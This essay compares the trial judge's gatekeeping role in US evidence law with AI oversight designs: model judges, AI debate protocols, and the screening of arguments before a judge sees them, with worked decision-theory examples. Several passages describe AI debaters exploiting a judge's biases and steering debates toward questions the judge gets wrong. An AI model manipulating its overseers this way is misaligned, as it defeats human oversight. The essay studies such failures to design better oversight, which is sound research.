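# Separating rulings on evidence from fact-finding in AI judge and debate protocols

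## The two roles in court and in AI oversight

In a jury trial, the judge acts as gatekeeper, deciding which evidence the jury may consider. The jury then weighs that evidence and decides what happened, which makes it the fact-finder.

Developers of AI systems face a related problem. They often have a human or a language model read another AI system's output and decide, for example, whether an answer is correct or which of two arguing systems is right. Some of what the reader sees may push the decision the wrong way. A developer can tell the reader to ignore such material or, as in a courtroom, have someone else remove it first.

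### How a trial court divides the work

Suppose a man is on trial in a US federal court for robbing a bank. The prosecutor wants to present four things to the jury: a teller who recognises the man, a letter bearing his name in which the writer boasts about the money, a robbery conviction from some years earlier, and a remark he made in private to his own lawyer. The defence objects to everything except the teller. The jury leaves the room, and the trial judge hears both sides and rules. The jury may see the letter if a reasonable jury could find that the man wrote it. The judge excludes the old conviction if the prosecutor's only purpose is to show that he is the sort of person who robs banks. The remark to the lawyer is excluded however revealing it is. When the jurors return, they hear the teller and read the letter, but they aren't told about the conviction or the remark.

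The ruling on the letter settles its admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider it. The jurors decide its weight, which is how much it should influence them, and the defence can still argue that someone forged it. Courts have trouble keeping to this distinction. Furman (2026), writing as chair of the committee responsible for the federal rules, recalled in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the admissibility requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, in effect leaving jurors to do screening that belonged to the court. A 2023 amendment tried to stop this.

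The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, govern all these rulings. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text as amended to December 1, 2024. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. In probability notation, an item E bears on a hypothesis H whenever P(H | E) differs from P(H), however slightly. Under Rule 402, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise, and irrelevant evidence is never admissible. Almost any useful evidence is therefore admissible by default, and much of the law of evidence consists of grounds for excluding it.

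Rule 403 contains the most general of those reasons. The court may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning its power to prove something. The word "substantially" favours admission, so an item whose dangers slightly exceed its usefulness still goes to the jury. The drafters' note, which Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) reprints, defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one, so harm to one side's case is not enough. The bank robber's old conviction shows the danger. It may have some bearing on the charge, but jurors could give it far more weight than it deserves, or convict because they think such a man belongs in prison whether or not he committed this crime. The drafters wrote a specific rule for evidence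 of this type rather than leave the balance to each trial judge. Rule 404 bars evidence of another crime when it is offered to show that a person acted in character, but permits it for other purposes, such as proving motive or identity.

The same item can therefore be admissible for one purpose and inadmissible for another. If a party asks in time, Rule 105 requires the court to restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. Suppose the defendant testifies, and the court admits the conviction to show that he may be an untruthful witness. The judge then tells the jurors to consider it when deciding whether to believe him, but not when deciding whether he robbed the bank. Lawyers call this a limiting instruction. An instruction to disregard goes further and tells jurors to completely ignore something they have heard.

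Courts rely heavily on limiting instructions. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time* (2021), a guide for practitioners in North Carolina, advises courts to consider whether a limiting instruction would suffice before they exclude evidence under Rule 403. But there have long been doubts that jurors can follow these instructions. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) recounts that the judge Learned Hand called doing so a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. Research on jurors has largely supported his view.

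Gatekeepers also make mistakes. Furman's committee reviewed the case law on using a defendant's past convictions to attack the defendant's credibility, and concluded that many courts had misapplied the test by letting in convictions that were inflammatory or closely resembled the crime charged. Appeals seldom correct the error, because a defendant can challenge such a ruling only after testifying. In May 2026 the committee voted 7 to 2 for a stricter test. According to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the change has since stalled after the executive arm of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, intervened and the Justice Department withdrew its support.

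### Questions for the trial judge and questions for the jury

Before a court can apply a rule of exclusion, someone often has to settle a fact. For example, the protection for a defendant's conversation with his lawyer may fail if a stranger was in the room. Rule 104(a) gives such preliminary questions to the court. Since the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in Bourjaily v. United States, the standard has been a preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not.

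The trial judge is not bound by the rules of evidence when answering these questions, except those on privilege, and so may look at inadmissible material, including the item in dispute. Justia's *Rule 104* (2010) reprints the drafting committee's practical reasons for this. A judge cannot rule on whether a statement went against the speaker's interest without reading it, and courts commonly listen to a child before ruling on whether the child is fit to testify. The committee also quoted with approval the view that exclusionary rules are "the child of the jury system" and should not bind a judge at a hearing on these questions.

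That freedom does little harm when the person who has it does not give the verdict. Rule 103(d) requires the court, as far as practicable, to keep every suggestion of inadmissible evidence from the jury, and Rule 104(c) requires it to hold any hearing on the admissibility of a confession where the jury cannot hear. The alternative is to give jurors all the evidence and tell them to disregard an item unless they first find that some disputed fact is true. Under that approach, according to the McCormick treatise on evidence, the aim of the exclusionary rule "would likely be frustrated". The Hawaii State Legislature includes this passage in the commentary on its own rule.

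Rule 104(b) nevertheless leaves one group of preliminary facts to the jury. Sometimes an item of evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true, which lawyers call conditional relevance. A spoken warning proves that a person had notice only if the person heard it, and the letter in the bank case amounts to an admission only if the defendant wrote it. The trial judge asks only whether the jury could reasonably find that the other fact is true. If it could, the jury decides whether it is. The drafters feared that if trial judges decided such questions alone, they would greatly restrict the jury's role, and in some cases virtually destroy it.

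There is also a psychological reason to separate the two roles. A juror who concludes that a letter is forged has little trouble ignoring it, because a forged letter proves nothing against the defendant. But if a juror hears a believable confession and then learns that the police obtained it illegally, the juror still has good reason to believe it. Jurors can safely rule on evidence themselves when the reason for excluding it also makes it unconvincing, but they need someone else to rule when the evidence would still persuade them.

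Conditional relevance may not last as a separate category. Furman's committee has proposed dropping it, reasoning that all relevance depends on some further fact. Every question of relevance would then depend on whether the fact-finder could reasonably find the item relevant. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the committee's explanation that jurors can judge relevance as well as the trial judge can. The present text still stands, since the proposal is open for public comment until February 15, 2027 (U.S. Courts, 2026).

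The same draft has an example that is relevant to building a gatekeeper for a machine. In a trial about an explosion, a witness is asked whether the defendant stored a certain fertiliser on the premises. Jurors from a farming state would probably know that the fertiliser is dangerous. Jurors from a city might not, so the court would probably require evidence of the danger before treating the question as relevant. The gatekeeper therefore has to consider what the particular fact-finder knows when making a ruling.

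### Two reasons for keeping relevant evidence out

Wistrich and colleagues sort the rules that exclude relevant evidence by their purpose. Accuracy-based exclusion keeps out evidence that the fact-finder is likely to misuse, which should bring the verdict closer to the truth. Rule 403's grounds of confusion and misleading the jury belong here. Policy-based exclusion protects a different interest, whatever the effect on accuracy. For example, courts exclude the remark to the lawyer so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers, even if it is the best evidence in the trial.

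Some rules have both purposes. Rule 408 bars settlement offers as proof that a claim is valid or invalid. A party may offer money simply to end the dispute, so the offer is poor evidence of a weak case. Courts also want people to settle. The drafters found this second reason more consistently persuasive, so Wistrich and colleagues class the rule as policy-based.

Accuracy-based exclusion has a counterpart in AI oversight. If the judge of an AI debate has a bias, the debaters can exploit it. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, an online essay, compares this to a market in which consumers misunderstand their own preferences, so prices can be efficient and still fail to reflect what people value. Sufficiently skilled debaters will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades, and an argument that works mainly through that difference is a candidate for exclusion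 even if it carries some information. This reasoning assumes that a judge can sometimes do better with less to read, which is disputable and needs its own defence.

Policy-based exclusion has no equally obvious counterpart. A company may keep its customers' private messages from a grader, but it does so for the customers' sake and would accept a less accurate grade as a result.

### Model judges and debate protocols

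A model judge is a language model that scores an output or decides who won a debate. In the simplest setup, a program sends the model one block of text containing the question, the answer to grade, perhaps a list of criteria, and an instruction to return a score. Developers use the scores to compare systems and can also use them as a reward in training.

Debate protocols are for cases in which the judge knows too little to assess an answer alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The authors hoped that debaters would win more often by exposing an opponent's falsehood than by telling one.

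The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. The analogy assumes a judge who can carry out only a limited number of steps, which grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Working directly, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those with a short proof that the judge can check. With a debate between optimal players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. The debate proposal left it to experiments to determine whether real humans judge well enough for the analogy to hold in practice.

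*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the usual experimental setup. The debaters debate a question about a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, which they can consult but the judge has not read. They can support their claims with certified quotations, which give the judge some reliable evidence. For other tasks, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on a related design, mentions links to scientific papers and code that the human judge can run. The story experiments withhold the text to simulate the gap between a human overseer and a far more capable system, not because the text might mislead the judge.

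Despite the name, the judge in a debate protocol corresponds to the jury in a trial, because that judge decides the disputed question. Usually no one is assigned the trial judge's role of ruling on evidence, so the debate judge does that too, as well as circumstances allow. In a typical teaching example from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, one copy of a language model argues that a new cancer drug is effective and another copy argues that it is not. A human then reads the transcript of both sides, which no one has screened, weighs the evidence and decides.

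Michael came close to the question of admissibility when an audience member asked whether training systems to win debates would also train them to manipulate. Michael's first safeguard was the opposing debater, who can point out the manipulation. The second was that the judge would accept arguments only from debaters who act in good faith, under rules of engagement that the judge sets and the opponent helps to enforce. In courtroom terms, the same person writes the rules of evidence, hears the offending argument, rules on it and then returns a verdict. A model judge is in the same position when its prompt includes a line such as "ignore any claims about the author's credentials". The model receives the claims and the instruction together and has to produce a score based on the whole prompt.

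In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge also does both jobs, ruling on evidence and finding the facts. Appeal courts presume that the judge ignores inadmissible evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested that presumption.

### O'Keefe's proposal

Cullen O'Keefe observed in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020) that trials are among the few places where people argue before a human arbiter for high stakes under strict limits on what they may argue. Long experience with such arguments might show which kinds tend to mislead. The post's examples include using a person's character to prove what the person did, relying on out-of-court statements, and attacking witnesses through their past convictions or religious beliefs.

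O'Keefe suggested two ways to use the rules. Developers could train AI debaters not to make certain types of argument, or a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the ultimate judge sees them.

Training debaters not to make forbidden arguments differs from having a mediator remove them more than the short post suggests. With training alone, nobody screens the debate itself. If a debater makes a forbidden argument anyway, the judge reads it, and the developers can only hope that the judge is able to ignore it. Someone must also spot violations during training, so this approach still requires screening. A mediator keeps forbidden arguments from reaching the judge, as a court does for a jury under Rule 103(d). But a mediator can let through a forbidden argument or remove a legitimate one, and the judge won't know that a removed argument is missing.

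A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, called the idea eminently sensible but cautioned that evidence law specialises in arguments about guilt and innocence and may not generalise. Evidence law is somewhat broader than that, since the federal rules also cover civil cases. A different concern about transfer remains, because O'Keefe's parallel depended on a human arbiter in both settings. Researchers have since used language models as judges in many debate experiments, and there is little reason to assume that a model makes the same mistakes as a juror.

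One reader of the post questioned whether the rules of evidence had become better at finding the truth over time. They might have evolved to serve the purposes of the legal system, whose relation to truth is complicated, and the people who changed them might have been mistaken about which evidence leads to wrong decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth is the rules' stated aim and that most of their content fits it. The bar for relevance is low, which roughly matches Bayesian reasoning, and most of the exclusions make sense as corrections for imperfect human reasoning. The legal system pursues its other goals mainly through other rules, such as time limits on bringing a case and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. O'Keefe granted that the privileges for lawyers and spouses put protecting relationships ahead of finding the truth, and added that courts read them narrowly for that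 reason.

This answers the first half of the doubt well but hardly addresses the second. Rule-makers can aim at truth and still misjudge what misleads a jury, and they get little feedback because a court seldom learns afterwards what happened. Debate researchers can choose questions whose answers they already know, try a rule, and count how often the judge is right with and without it. The rules of evidence are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses to test in AI debate, but they give only weak support for conclusions about it.

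### Measuring what an instruction leaves behind

Whether one judge can safely do both jobs depends on how well people and models disregard what they have seen. Experimenters can measure this by giving the same case to three randomly assigned groups. The first group never sees the contested item, the second sees it and may use it, and the third sees it and is then told to disregard it.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the three groups, in that order, that vote to convict. The full effect of the item is *b* − *a*. The instruction removed *b* − *c* of it, and the remaining *c* − *a* is the residual influence. Suppose 40% convict without hearing a confession, 70% convict after hearing it, and 55% convict after hearing it and being told to ignore it. The instruction then removed 15 points of a 30-point effect, and the residual influence is the other 15.

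All three groups are necessary. Without the first, an experimenter would see convictions fall from 70% to 55% and might report that the instruction works. Without the second, an experimenter who found no difference between the other two could not tell whether the instruction worked or the item never mattered. The third group's conviction rate can also fall outside the range of the other two. If *c* is higher than *b*, the instruction backfired, perhaps by drawing attention to the item, as some legal scholars have long warned. If *c* is lower than *a*, the participants overcorrected and the residual influence is negative.

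The design also works for model judges, and one part of it is easier. Experiments on jurors must compare different people, because a person who has read a confession cannot undo having read it. With a model, a developer can give the same judge the same case three times, each time in a fresh context (a new call that contains none of the earlier conversation).

The first group represents a fact-finder behind a separate gatekeeper who makes no mistakes, and the third represents a judge who rules on the evidence and then decides the case. The difference between their verdicts measures the effect of giving one judge both jobs. If the excluded evidence is a privileged remark to a lawyer, any remaining influence on the verdict defeats the rule, because the rule isn't meant to improve accuracy. If the evidence was excluded to make verdicts more accurate, the experimenter also has to know how often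 each group got the answer right, since a shifted verdict may still be correct.

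## When withholding evidence makes a judge more accurate

Excluding evidence to improve accuracy assumes that a fact-finder can sometimes decide better with less evidence. A well-known theorem in decision theory seems to rule this out.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Suppose a gambler is thinking of betting on a horse. He could estimate its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact plus everything else he knows about the race. Ayer was criticising a theory that treats each estimate as correct relative to its own evidence and so gives the gambler no reason to prefer the fuller one.

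The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his proof and several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Good considers someone who must choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Someone who chooses immediately picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is worth

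maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Now suppose the same person can first make a free observation, with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. After each result, the person updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best act for that result. Averaged over the results, this is worth

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

For each hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1, so the first expression equals maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ. The two expressions now differ only in whether the maximum over acts is taken outside or inside the sum over results. Someone who looks first can fit the act to the result, but could also choose the same act every time, as someone who chooses immediately must, so looking can never have lower expected utility. It has higher expected utility unless a single act is best whatever the result.

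In *The principle of total evidence reprised*, Taroni, Aitken and colleagues apply this reasoning to criminal trials. By the time a case reaches court, the parties have already gathered their evidence, so the court needs little extra effort to consider it. By their account, the court in a Venetian murder trial relied only on DNA from a necklace and set aside a fingermark in the victim's blood and shoe marks that didn't match the defendant, although the laboratory had already done the tests. They also repeat a proof that new evidence reduces the expected error of a probability judgement, and quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that "cost should be the only reason for ruling evidence to be inadmissible". Lindley applied this even to evidence of a defendant's bad character, but added that the theory might have left out some material fact about legal practice.

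In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines what its proof assumes. The person must know how likely each result is under each hypothesis, update correctly, and be able to look at the evidence without any expense or effort. The proof also treats the process that produces the evidence as fixed, but in a trial or debate the parties choose what to show and can change their choices when the rules change.

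### A fact-finder who overreacts

A judge's simplest error is to misjudge how strong a piece of evidence is. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) cites Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil for the point that admitting useful evidence can be counterproductive if fact-finders give it the wrong weight. A small example shows how wrong the weight must be before excluding the evidence helps.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an item of evidence appears with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The fact-finder reports a probability that the claim is true. The error is the squared difference between that probability and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false.

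A fact-finder who uses the item correctly reports 0.6 when it appears and 0.4 when it doesn't, for an expected error of 0.24. One who never sees items of this kind, and doesn't treat their absence as evidence, always reports 0.5, for an expected error of 0.25. Using the item correctly therefore reduces the expected error by only 0.01.

Now suppose a fact-finder reports 0.9 whenever an item appears and 0.5 when none does. When the weak item appears, the claim is true 60% of the time, so the expected error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. When no item appears, it is 0.25. Each case occurs half the time, so the average error is 0.29. If the item were withheld, the fact-finder would always report 0.5, and the error would fall to 0.25.

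The same calculation gives a very different result for a strong item, which appears with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false.

| Fact-finder | Expected error, weak item | Expected error, strong item |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the item correctly | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Never sees the item | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reports 0.9 if an item appears, 0.5 if not | 0.29 | 0.17 |

If *q* is the correct probability after seeing an item and *r* is the fact-finder's report, the expected error is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Only the second term depends on the report. Exclusion leaves the report at 0.5, so it lowers the expected error when the fact-finder would otherwise report a probability further from *q* than 0.5 is. For the weak item, *q* is 0.6, so exclusion lowers the error once the report would exceed 0.7. The fact-finder can therefore move twice as far from 0.5 as the evidence justifies before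 withholding the item improves accuracy.

Excluding the strong item leaves the fact-finder at 0.5, which is 0.4 away from the correct answer of 0.9. A fact-finder who sees the item and becomes completely certain is only 0.1 away, so no amount of overreaction justifies excluding it. With even prior odds and this measure of error, the same is true of any item that should raise the probability to 0.75 or more. A measure that penalized confident mistakes more heavily would strengthen the case for exclusion, but overreaction is mainly a reason to exclude weak evidence.

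The gatekeeper therefore has to be good at telling weak items from strong ones. Excluding a strong item lowers this fact-finder's accuracy by 0.08, while excluding a weak one raises it by 0.04. Both kinds of item appear in half of all cases, so more than two thirds of exclusions must be of weak items for verdicts to improve. A gatekeeper who was right 60% of the time would make verdicts less accurate. This is a reason to favour admission in doubtful cases, as Rule 403 does.

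Fact-finders can't be relied on to ask for the exclusion themselves. Good's theorem concerns what people expect by their own probabilities, which may be wrong. Someone who mistakes the weak item for the strong one, and updates perfectly on that assumption, expects an error of 0.09 from looking, but the actual error is 0.33. By the theorem, this person should look, and only somebody with better information about the item's strength can see that looking is a mistake.

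*Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) asks how anyone who wants to protect jurors from their own bias would know where productive updating stops and undue bias begins. A trial court can rarely tell, but the developer of a model judge can, using questions with known answers. The developer can take the cases where a certain kind of item appears, estimate *q* as the share of claims that are true, and compare that estimate with the judge's average report.

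### When the parties choose what to show

So far we have assumed that the item appears by chance, but in a debate someone chooses to present it. If a debater can always find a weak item like this, whether or not the claim is true, the item carries no information. A judge who learned the item's strength from cases in which nobody selected the evidence will still report 0.6. That judge's expected error is 0.26, slightly worse than with exclusion, and the judge who reports 0.9 has an expected error of 0.41. Since skilled debaters exploit a judge's biases, the selection is likely to be worst for the items that increase the judge's error most.

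A judge who understood the debaters' strategy would discount the item completely and lose nothing. But *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) shows with a formal model that even a rational judge can find the strategy difficult to understand. In the model, a litigant has private knowledge about the case and may also hold a document. The jury estimates the probability that the litigant's claim is true, and its payoff depends on the squared error, as above.

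Bull and Watson give the example of a man accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. He may have a surveillance video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the shop in time, so the video is evidence of his innocence but not proof. They call this information the video's face-value signal. His decision to produce the video may also reveal something about what he privately knows, and the jury has to guess what sort of defendant would produce it.

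Suppose an innocent defendant withholds the video because he fears that jurors will read it as a sign of guilt. A guilty defendant expects them to believe it, so he plays it in court. The jurors assume that only an innocent defendant would play it. Each of them has reasoned sensibly from a belief about the others, but the video leads the jurors to think the guilty defendant is innocent.

The damage can be large. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, defendants know whether they are guilty, and the video exists for 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones. The jurors' expected error is 0.24 if they see every video that exists, and 0.25 if the court excludes all such videos. If the court admits them and jurors hold the beliefs just described, the expected error is about 0.48. Compared with excluding the video, admitting it could lower the expected error by 0.01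 or raise it by about 0.23.

Bull and Watson conclude that a court should exclude a document when the litigant's possible private knowledge is strong compared with the document's face value. This conclusion depends on judging each rule by the worst result that rational people could produce. In their model, if everyone correctly predicts everyone else, the document never misleads, and the jury does at least as well with it as without it. They defend the pessimistic standard by arguing that most litigants and jurors have little experience of court or of each other. This argument applies rather well to a human who judges a few debates between highly trained systems, but less well to a model judge that has faced the same debaters thousands of times.

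In the model, the risk also shrinks as the document becomes more likely to come out whatever the litigant does. In a debate where both sides can search the same source, each can often supply what the other left out. Forcing disclosure may then be a better remedy than exclusion, since it preserves the document's face value.

Exclusion can also lead parties to find better evidence. *Conditional Relevance Reinterpreted* (Nance, 1990) explains part of evidence law by the principle that parties should present the best evidence reasonably available. If a litigant can't use a second-hand account, he has a reason to find the witness. A debate protocol might similarly refuse a paraphrase when the debater could have quoted the source. Good's proof compares seeing an item with not seeing it, but here the choice is between the paraphrase and the quotation, and the judge may well be more accurate with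 the quotation.

### When attention is limited

Lester and colleagues defend excluding evidence even when jurors are fully rational. In their model, jurors find evidence tiring to process and study an item only if it seems worth the effort. Because a wrong verdict mostly affects other people, jurors tend to study too little. The court can't pay them to think harder, so it can only choose which evidence to show them.

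In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was travelling faster than 50 miles per hour. Before hearing any evidence, the juror thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong answer. The juror also loses 5 points for processing one piece of evidence, which reveals whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and 35 points for processing another, which reveals whether it was between 10 and 50.

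With no evidence, the juror is wrong half the time and expects to lose 50 points. Studying the easy item reduces the chance of error to 30%, and the expected loss, including effort, is 35 points. Studying the hard item reduces the chance of error to 10%, but it takes so much more effort that the expected loss is 45 points. Studying both removes all doubt, but the effort brings the loss to 40 points. The juror therefore studies only the easy item and is wrong 30% of the time. If the court excludes the easy item, the juror does best by studying the hard one, and the error rate falls to 10%.

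Under this theory, more informative evidence can make a juror less accurate. If the easy item reveals only whether the speed was between 0 and 10, the juror learns so little from it that they also study the hard item, and they always get the right answer. If the easy item is made more informative, the juror goes back to skipping the hard item, and the error rate rises from zero to 30%. Lester and colleagues conclude that a court may need to exclude more evidence when jurors are better at reading it. The gatekeeper in the overreaction example would instead admit more evidence as the fact-finder improved. Whether to exclude more or less evidence as a judge improves therefore depends on which problem that judge has.

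Exclusion doesn't always help tired jurors either. Some pieces of evidence are worth more together than apart. The authors' example is a man suspected of belonging to the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, some of whose members cut off a little finger as a penance. Neither his Japanese ancestry nor a missing finger proves much alone, but together they suggest membership. If all the evidence in a case is like this, and studying one item doesn't make the others harder to study, the authors prove that exclusion can't improve the verdict. Exclusion helps only when an item that is easy to study can replace a better one, such as a parking ticket in place of a toll record showing that a car entered the city. The authors think this is common when two sides tell competing stories, as in a debate.

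Lester and colleagues conclude that a court needs wide discretion, because the right ruling on one item depends on all the others. They contrast this with the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument for fixed rules, which concerns conduct before any trial. Sanchirico argues that the threat of punishment deters people best when it depends on things they can still affect, and they can't change their past record. But a rule can influence people's conduct only if they can predict it. The same applies to training AI debaters. They can learn to avoid a forbidden argument if the gatekeeper forbids it consistently, and will learn much less from rulings that vary with the rest of the transcript.

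### Free proof and rules of weight

Jeremy Bentham thought that binding rules of evidence did more harm than good. He preferred a system now usually called free proof, in which the fact-finder considers all relevant evidence and gives each item the weight it deserves. Twining (2019) writes in *Bentham’s Theory of Evidence* that Bentham mainly sought "rectitude of decision", the correct application of good law to true facts. A rule written in advance is bound to cover some items it shouldn't and miss others it should, so Bentham would have replaced the rules with cautionary advice. He had little patience with appeals to fairness towards the accused. Lee (2025) recounts in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding* that Bentham compared such appeals to a foxhunter giving the fox a head start.

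Bentham allowed exclusion to prevent excessive delay, vexation or expense, which is close to Good's condition that the evidence be free. According to *Less Evidence, Better Knowledge* (Ehrenberg, 2015), he also favoured excluding second-hand testimony when the original speaker could be questioned without too much trouble. So he accepted exclusion to obtain better evidence, but not to protect a fact-finder from error.

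The usual reply is that real fact-finders fall short of Bentham's ideal. Lee compares Bentham with the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who stresses the limits that institutions and human psychology place on reasoning, and concludes that admitting more evidence doesn't necessarily bring a court closer to the truth. Ehrenberg offers a reply that would apply even to ideal jurors. In everyday life, people accept second-hand reports by looser standards than a trial's. Ehrenberg argues that admitting such reports pulls a trial towards those standards, so that different defendants face different tests of what counts as knowledge. This is a reason to want uniform standards across cases, but it doesn't show that excluding second-hand reports would help ideal jurors make fewer errors. Good's theorem implies that it wouldn't if the evidence took no resources to gather and use.

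A more practical objection to exclusion is that a court could instead correct the weight fact-finders give to evidence they misjudge. Barzun (2008), in *Rules of Weight*, suggests that a court could admit hearsay, for example, and tell the fact-finder to give it little weight. The idea is old. Roman law required two witnesses to convict for certain crimes, and the first treatise on the English law of evidence, published in 1754, ranked types of evidence by strength. When Charles Moore tried to revive such rules in 1908, John Henry Wigmore, the leading American authority on evidence, called it "moral treason", because weighing evidence was the jury's job. Barzun answers that courts already limit the jury's freedom in many ways, and that most cases never reach a jury. Wigmore's objection hardly applies to a model judge, since nobody has a constitutional interest in letting a language model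 weigh evidence freely.

In the worked example, a rule of weight gives a lower expected error than exclusion if the fact-finder obeys it. Suppose the gatekeeper can't tell weak items from strong ones, and tells the fact-finder to report 0.6 whenever either kind appears. The expected error is then 0.245 for weak items and 0.215 for strong ones, compared with 0.25 under exclusion. The rule also improves on leaving the fact-finder alone whenever weak items outnumber strong ones, whereas exclusion does so only when there are more than twice as many weak items as strong ones.

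A fact-finder may not fully follow an instruction to give an item less weight. The overreacting fact-finder reports 0.9 for a weak item that deserves 0.6. An instruction that lowers the report to 0.8 helps, but excluding the item is still better unless the report falls below 0.7, which requires removing more than two thirds of the excess. Bentham's cautionary advice has the same problem, as does an instruction to disregard the item, which is a rule of weight with the weight set to zero. Whether to exclude an item or correct its weight therefore depends largely on how well a given person or model follows such instructions.

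### Ruling on one item at a time

The worked example also simplifies by having the gatekeeper rule on one item in isolation. Ten independent weak items, each as informative as the one above, would together raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to about 0.98. A gatekeeper who excluded each item as weak would therefore exclude evidence that is nearly conclusive when combined.

Legal scholars have argued for decades about a version of this problem, which they call conditional relevance. Under Rule 104(b), for example, whether a spoken warning is relevant to what a person knew depends on whether the person heard it. In 1980 Vaughn Ball called conditional relevance a myth. He argued that if there is any chance the person heard the warning, evidence of it makes it slightly more likely that the person knew of the danger. Relevance requires nothing more, so the special rule either does nothing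 or excludes relevant evidence.

Nance illustrates the point with a hundred separate warnings to one person. If the person had a 5% chance of hearing each warning, and the chances were independent, the probability that they heard at least one is over 99%. A gatekeeper who admitted a warning only with proof that the person probably heard it would exclude all of them.

Others, including Friedman in *Conditional probative value*, think Ball went too far. Friedman considers an assault trial in which the accused has blood type A. That alone proves nothing, since people with type A are no more prone to assault than anyone else. But if the defence also shows that the attacker had type B, the accused is almost certainly innocent. The accused's blood type therefore has no value as evidence until the attacker's is known. Friedman still agrees with much of Ball's criticism, and would have courts ask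 how much an item's value depends on other evidence instead of whether it is relevant at all.

*Conditional Relevance and Conditional Admissibility* (Kotzen, 2023) uses a lottery to show where Ball's reasoning fails. Someone who hasn't looked at her ticket learns that the winning number is above 10. This makes it more likely that her ticket and the winning ticket are both number 82. But her overall chance of winning doesn't change, because the news also rules out a win with any number from 1 to 10. So evidence can make one way for a conclusion to be true more likely without making the conclusion itself more likely.

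Replying to Kotzen in *Kotzen, Conditional Relevancy, and the Difficulties of Cross-Disciplinary Dialogue*, Allen (2024) defends Ball and complains that Kotzen reaches the same conclusion as the people he criticises. Both sides agree on the main practical point. Every item of evidence depends on some further premise, and the test for admission should be equally strict whether the fact-finder already knows that premise or has to learn it from other evidence.

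Kotzen's test is useful for designing a gatekeeper. It admits two items that depend on each other only if each would pass ordinary scrutiny assuming the other is admitted, and the pair also passes as a package. Testing only the package would let a party attach a prejudicial item to an unrelated strong one and get both admitted on their combined merit. An automated gatekeeper that gives one score to a debater's whole speech could easily make this mistake, though Allen finds it preposterous that a trial judge would. The separate test of each item is therefore worth keeping.

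### Tolerating errors that nobody has located

All these arguments require the gatekeeper to know something about where the fact-finder goes wrong. Debate theorists have studied the opposite case, in which the judge makes some systematic errors and nobody knows where they are. A debate ends in questions for the judge, and skilled debaters can steer it towards those the judge gets wrong.

One proposal assumes that the judge gives wrong answers to at most a small fraction ε of the questions in some distribution. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with anything he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. If Alice can still win, her case doesn't depend on any small group of answers that might be mistaken. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, she wins exactly when she has an argument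 that can survive that many errors.

Bob's set would be far too long to write down. The proposal therefore freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asks Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time. Sampling from the distribution checks that he doesn't reject too many questions. The scheme may be hard in practice, because Cliff must have worked out much of his strategy in advance.

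The choice of distribution is a more serious problem. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask might be wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters would raise. Bob might also have too much power. If the dispute is whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Bob could overwrite every answer that mattered, and Alice would lose even if she was right, unless she could prove the point without the judge's help.

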